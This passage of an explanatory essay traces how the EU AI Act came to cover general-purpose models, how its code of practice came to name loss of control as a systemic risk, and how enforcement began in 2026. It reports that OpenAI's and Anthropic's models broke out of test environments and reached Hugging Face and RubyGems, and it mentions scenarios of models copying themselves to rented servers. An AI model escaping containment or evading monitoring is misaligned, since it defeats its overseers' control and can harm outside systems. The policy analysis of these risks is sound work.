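| Parliament's position | June 2023 | All foundation models | The same, plus environment, democracy and the rule of law |
| Paper by France, Germany and Italy | November 2023 | Applications, with self-regulation for models | Abuse, bias |
| Final Act | Agreed December 2023 | All general-purpose models, with more duties for the most capable | All of these, plus misuse for weapons and loss of control |

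The Council had been working on rules for general-purpose AI since 2022, so the public warnings of 2023 were probably not the main cause of those rules. A second test is whether the rules refer to loss of control. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying for such rules since 2021, so people worried about catastrophic risk may have had some influence before most researchers had signed any statement. KIRA also says in its German lobby register entry, *AI Act* (2024), that it pressed for the Act to include general-purpose AI. Such an entry shows what an organisation asked for, but not whether it had any influence.

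The pause letter probably strengthened a resolve in Parliament that ChatGPT had already created. Parliament's stricter version came after both, and the reply by its twelve members is direct evidence that the letter affected the debate. But five weeks is very little time for a letter to change a complex legal text, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* links the debate about special rules to the sudden popularity of such systems. Parliament also justified its rules on grounds of health, rights and democracy rather than control of AI.

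The recital on control reflects the warnings more closely, but indirectly. Its phrase about control and human intent comes almost word for word from the declaration that 28 countries and the EU agreed at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. Much of the recital's list, including the self-copying models, matches the code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days earlier. France, Germany and Italy had proposed the G7 process as a basis for self-regulation. Scientists such as Bengio had helped put loss of control on governments' agendas, and governments then reused the phrase from one document to the next. This sequence offers no evidence that a letter from academics on the continent influenced the recital.

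If the Act came from the older European ideas, we would expect it to predate the warnings, to concern health, safety and rights, and to require documentation, testing and incident reports. Most of the Act fits that description, and so does the *Le Monde* op-ed in which Bengio and colleagues compared AI developers to other advanced industries. But European product law doesn't normally regulate an object by the amount of work that went into making it. The compute threshold is closer to the American executive order of 30 October 2023, which set a reporting requirement at 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in Spain's first proposal. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also asks whether the agreement departed from the Act's original way of classifying risk.

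Finally, if industrial policy explains the outcome, countries with companies to protect should have resisted late in the negotiations, and the rules should have spared those companies. The timing of the resistance fits. In May 2022 France was drafting rules for general-purpose systems, but in November 2023, when Mistral was seven months old, it led the opposition to binding rules for models. This was not a complete reversal, since the three governments' paper still accepted rules for systems. The rules also fit, because the lower tier had far fewer duties than Parliament had wanted and no European model reached the threshold for the higher tier at the time.

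However, the three governments lost on their two clearest demands, as the duties for models are binding and there are two tiers. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the result a major victory for the big technology companies, and quotes Mistral's head calling the Act "perfectly manageable" and Andrulis calling it "fine". They may have been satisfied because lobbying succeeded, or because the upper tier had never threatened them.

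European ideas of product safety therefore explain the largest part of the text, and industrial policy best explains why the duties for ordinary models are so light. The warnings probably contributed most to the special treatment of the most capable models and to the recital, but it is hard to say how much because the decisive meetings were private. The public record doesn't show who brought the Bletchley phrase into the recital, whether this happened before or after the agreement of 8 December, or which of the November letters ministers read. It also doesn't explain why the threshold fell from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ during the last ten days of negotiation, a change that brought GPT-4 under the stricter rules and left every European model outside them.

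## The code of practice and enforcement of the AI Act, 2024 to 2026

Article 55 of the AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, but it leaves open which risks those are and how much testing is enough. In 2024 the European Commission's AI Office gave these questions to outside experts, who answered them in a voluntary code of practice. The researchers' names are on the code's cover, so their influence on it is easy to show, unlike any particular researcher's influence on the Act.

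### The 13 drafters

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office invited companies, academics and civil society groups to help draw up the code. It appointed the chairs and vice-chairs, according to the European Commission. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt only with systemic risk, covering how to assess it, which technical safeguards to use, and how a company should organise responsibility for it.

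Nuria Oliver, who directs the ELLIS foundation in Alicante, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, co-chaired the first group. Matthias Samwald, who works on AI in medicine in Vienna, chaired the group on risk assessment. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford, chaired the group on governance.

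Nine people wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Samwald seems to be the only one with an academic post in continental Europe. Most of the others worked in Canada, Britain or the United States. Daniel Privitera, one of Bengio's two vice-chairs, heads KIRA in Berlin, which had lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose models.

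The nine people who led the three groups on systemic risk did not represent the full range of opinion. Bengio had signed the extinction statement and Samwald the pause letter, while none of the nine shared the views of Yann LeCun or Virginia Dignum. The AI Office may not have intended this. It needed people who knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and most of those people had learned how because they were worried about the dangers.

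The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) records that more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code. The first draft drew 354 written submissions, and companies that build the models presented their feedback in separate workshops. The drafters planned to finish by April 2025, according to Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but the final text came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. With so many people involved, nobody can trace a given sentence to Samwald or Bengio, although both put their names to the whole code.

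### From six risks to four

The drafters published three drafts of the code, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025). The first, by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, named six systemic risks that every provider of a top-tier model would have to examine. The third draft listed four, and the final code kept those four.

| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final code (July 2025) |
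|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Required | Required | Required |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required | Required |
| Harmful manipulation | Required | Required | Required |
| AI that automates AI research | Required | No separate entry | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Optional | Only if the provider's own analysis finds it |

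Loss of control therefore went from a phrase in a recital of the Act to one of four risks that a company must always examine. The four do not include discrimination, which appears in the same recital.

There is a reasonable legal argument for treating discrimination and loss of control differently. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants just as well as a new one. But this argument is weaker than it seems, because small models can also write manipulative messages, and manipulation stayed on the code's list of systemic risks. The stronger reason is probably practical. The Act has separate rules for software that ranks job applicants or decides on loans, but no other rules for models that escape their developers' control.

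In its safety framework of December 2023, OpenAI was already tracking nearly the same four kinds of risk as the code: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the autonomy of its models. The worried academics therefore did not invent the list. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, later wrote a sample framework for companies, drawing mainly on the code's third draft and partly on developers' existing policies, and had no difficulty combining the two. The code allowed the AI Office to check commitments that some companies had already made voluntarily.

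### What a provider has to do

A company that follows the code first writes a framework that sets out how it will judge its models. It then goes through four steps before it puts a model on the market, and again when circumstances change enough:

1. It identifies the risks. The four named ones are always on the list, and the company looks for others through a structured process. For each risk it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.
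2. It analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how the harm would unfold and estimating how likely and how serious it is. It continues to monitor the model after release.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it set in its framework.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

For loss of control, the company might use the scenario that Jonas Geiping described to journalists, in which a model copies itself to a rented server. The company would look up earlier incidents and test in a closed environment whether the model can find and use the access it would need. If the model succeeded in three out of 100 attempts and the framework allowed none, the company would have to restrict the model's access or improve its monitoring, and test again. It must also estimate when it will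 have a model that reaches the next level of danger, and explain the estimate.

The third step is the weak point, because the company sets the threshold its model must meet and judges whether the model meets it. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework and can object, but it depends heavily on what the company reports. A fixed threshold for all companies would be easier to enforce, but in 2025 nobody knew where to set one for loss of control, and a bad threshold in an official document could have lasted for years.

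Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that gap in knowledge. They refer to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of data does not justify ignoring a serious risk, and want companies to consider trends in AI research when they identify risks. On this point the drafters sided with the people who had signed the warnings rather than with sceptics, who usually ask for proof before regulation.

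### Objections from companies and rights groups

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow Europe down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also signed. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the chapter on safety and security and rejected those on transparency and copyright.

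xAI's choice suggests that the catastrophic risks were not what companies minded most. A duty to test for bioweapons costs money, but a copyright policy can affect what a developer trains its models on in the first place. Meta's complaint that the code exceeds the Act has some basis, since Article 55 doesn't mention tiers of risk or forecasts. But a code that only repeated the Act would have been useless to the companies that had asked for guidance.

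Civil society groups made the opposite objection, that the code covered too few risks. After the third draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe criticised the decision to make assessing the risk of discrimination optional, and Reporters Without Borders left the process. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, protested to the Commission that the drafters were narrowing a law Parliament had passed. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the final code still covers other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but separately from the four it specifies.

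The rights groups had a good case about the text, because Recital 110 doesn't rank the risks, and lawmakers could have written that discrimination came second if they had wanted that. Their case about the consequences is weaker, because the final code still requires a company to look for other systemic risks and to treat any it finds in the same way as the four fixed risks. How much this requirement helps depends on whether companies look hard for risks that nobody has named for them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) also separates the structured search from the four fixed risks when it compares the code with companies' own policies.

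Dignum and Olle Häggström had been having the same dispute about distraction in Sweden, but here it concerned a specific list of risks. Häggström could argue that adding loss of control didn't require removing discrimination, since the first draft had room for six risks, though Dignum could reply that discrimination had been removed anyway.

### The scientific panel

The Act also involves researchers in applying its rules through a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission invited applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. By then, the duties for general-purpose models had applied for ten months.

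Panel members serve renewable two-year terms. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, they may not work for a provider of AI models or have a contract with one. Under the European Commission's (2025) rules, at least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. No country may have more than three members.

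The European Commission published a list of 60 members, 49 of them from those countries, one more than the minimum. Every EU member state has at least one. Germany and France have three each, the same as Poland and Belgium, so the panel's makeup gives little indication of where the research takes place.

Nationality also does not reliably show where a member works. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is Irish but works at Cambridge, and the University of Cambridge says four other members are current or former staff of one of its centres. Marius Hobbhahn is German and runs Apollo Research in London. Sahar Abdelnabi, from Egypt, and Maksym Andriushchenko, from Ukraine, both lead groups in Tübingen. Roughly 25 to 30 of the 60 members work at universities or research institutes on the continent, based on their publicly known posts. This is an estimate because some members hold two posts and others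 have changed jobs.

They come from more varied fields than the code's drafters do. Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko, Mario Fritz in Saarbrücken and Daniel Paleka in Zurich study the security and safety of AI models. José Hernández-Orallo in Valencia works on measuring what AI can do. Raja Chatila comes from robotics, Maarten de Rijke in Amsterdam from search engines and Fredrik Heintz in Linköping from autonomous systems. Michèle Finck in Tübingen and Maarten Herbosch in Leuven are lawyers, Judith Simon in Hamburg is an ethicist, and Jakub Growiec in Warsaw is an economist.

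At least three members (Bengio, Hernández-Orallo and Karl Tuyls) signed the extinction statement, and Chatila and Samwald signed the pause letter. A random draw of European AI researchers would probably have included fewer signatories, since nearly all of them signed neither. But the Commission wanted expertise in subjects such as cyberattacks, misuse and new systemic risks, and people who consider those subjects science fiction had little reason to apply.

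Bengio, Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard, four of the code's 13 drafters, are also on the panel. They know well what the code was supposed to achieve, but they also have an interest in seeing it succeed, so the judgment of the other 56 members will matter if the code needs major changes.

The panel's strongest instrument is the "qualified alert" under Article 90. The panel can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the upper tier although nobody has classified it there. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and decides whether to use its powers to investigate. If the Commission needs to test the model, it can appoint panel members to do so.

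An alert lets scientists raise a problem without waiting for an official to notice it, which is valuable when the dangerous ability is new. Its usefulness depends on access, however, because outside researchers can test a model that is on sale but rarely know how a company's unreleased models behave. The panel can ask the Commission to request such information on its behalf.

### Which rules the EU postponed

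In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main obligations for two years. Mistral also agreed to sign the code that month. The Commission said there would be no delay at that time, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In September Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, still opposed a delay but stressed that technical standards had to be ready, MLex reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*.

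The standards were not ready, so on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. One of these rules is the duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it for certain sensitive purposes. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) now gives the date as 2 December 2027.

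The duties for general-purpose models and the power to enforce them took effect on time. The rules on AI used to assess job applicants and loans, which most European critics of the extinction debate considered more urgent, came later than the rules on bioweapons and loss of control. They took longer because dozens of industries needed standards for high-risk systems, whereas the upper tier of general-purpose models involved a handful of companies and already had a code of practice. Nobody seems to have decided that discrimination mattered less, but catastrophic risk has become more prominent relative to the older concerns in what the EU can enforce today.

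AI researchers on the continent seem to have taken little part in the argument over postponement. In autumn 2026, supporters of strict rules sent a letter to EU leaders. The think tanks The Future Society and Pour Demain and the French Center for AI Safety wrote it, and two members of the European Parliament and several researchers joined them. According to Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, they asked the EU to enforce the Act and the code in full, to build the capacity to check companies' claims instead of relying on them, and to support an international body for AI stability. The only researcher Uuk names is Stuart Russell of Berkeley, so the letter isn't much evidence of what researchers on the continent think.

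Their second demand is the most useful because it addresses the weakness in the code's third step, but it would also cost the most. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism in Europe that enforcement was too slow and had too few resources. More information requests or higher fines would not solve that problem if the AI Office lacked people who could tell whether a company's test was any good.

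### The first enforcement cases

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines (Tech Policy Press). It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. In its statement on the start of enforcement, the Commission listed loss of control as a systemic risk, along with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

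By then the Commission had a case to consider, the break-ins that summer by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It began with general requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). It asked about security, testing by outsiders and monitoring of models in use. The security questions covered whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to a speech by Virkkunen reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

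OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On 9 October Virkkunen met the scientific panel for a special session on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor the newest models, and AI that improves AI.

The panel then helped write further questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the two companies to list every case in which a model had breached its containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The panel's help with these questions is the most direct influence on enforcement that researchers can be shown to have had, and it came through ordinary advice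 rather than the formal alert procedure.

The incidents also revealed a gap in reporting. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face, but it had not reported an earlier incident in May, when its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Joana Soares writes that the Commission has confirmed that the Act required a report. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, the Leuven member of the panel that advises the AI Office, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

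### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence is that these were tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Joana Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment something goes on sale. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

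The Commission takes a much broader view, saying that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) likewise argues that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it to the public.

Article 2(8) has an exception for testing "in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials of AI systems outside the laboratory, with rules about consent and supervision. The Commission could argue that the exception covers a test that accidentally reached Hugging Face's servers, but that would be a stretch.

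The code gives the Commission a better argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and so accepted that providers should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Their frameworks must take account of the models they are developing or using as well as the ones they sell. A voluntary code can't extend the scope of a law, so breaking the code is not automatically an offence. But both companies already sell models that fall under Article 55. If a break-in shows that a company's methods for judging risk don't work, the Commission can ask whether the same methods were good enough for the models on the market.

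Timing is also a problem, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened in July and the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. Lawyers for the company would surely object to a penalty for the break-in. A failure that continued into the autumn, such as an inadequate framework left uncorrected, would be easier to punish.

The purpose of the rules supports the Commission's reading, because a law that applied only from the day of sale would not cover cases like those of summer 2026. But courts interpret exemptions by their wording as well as their purpose, and they are especially careful when large fines are involved. If the Commission lost, lawmakers would have to decide openly whether to regulate AI laboratories as well as AI products.

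Even a win might change little by itself. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Joana Soares that a company can respond to a ban by shutting the model down and switching to another. He would rather have regulators clarify which precautions they can demand, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. That modest rule would have prevented the break-ins if the companies had enforced it properly.

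On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Two days later Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies.
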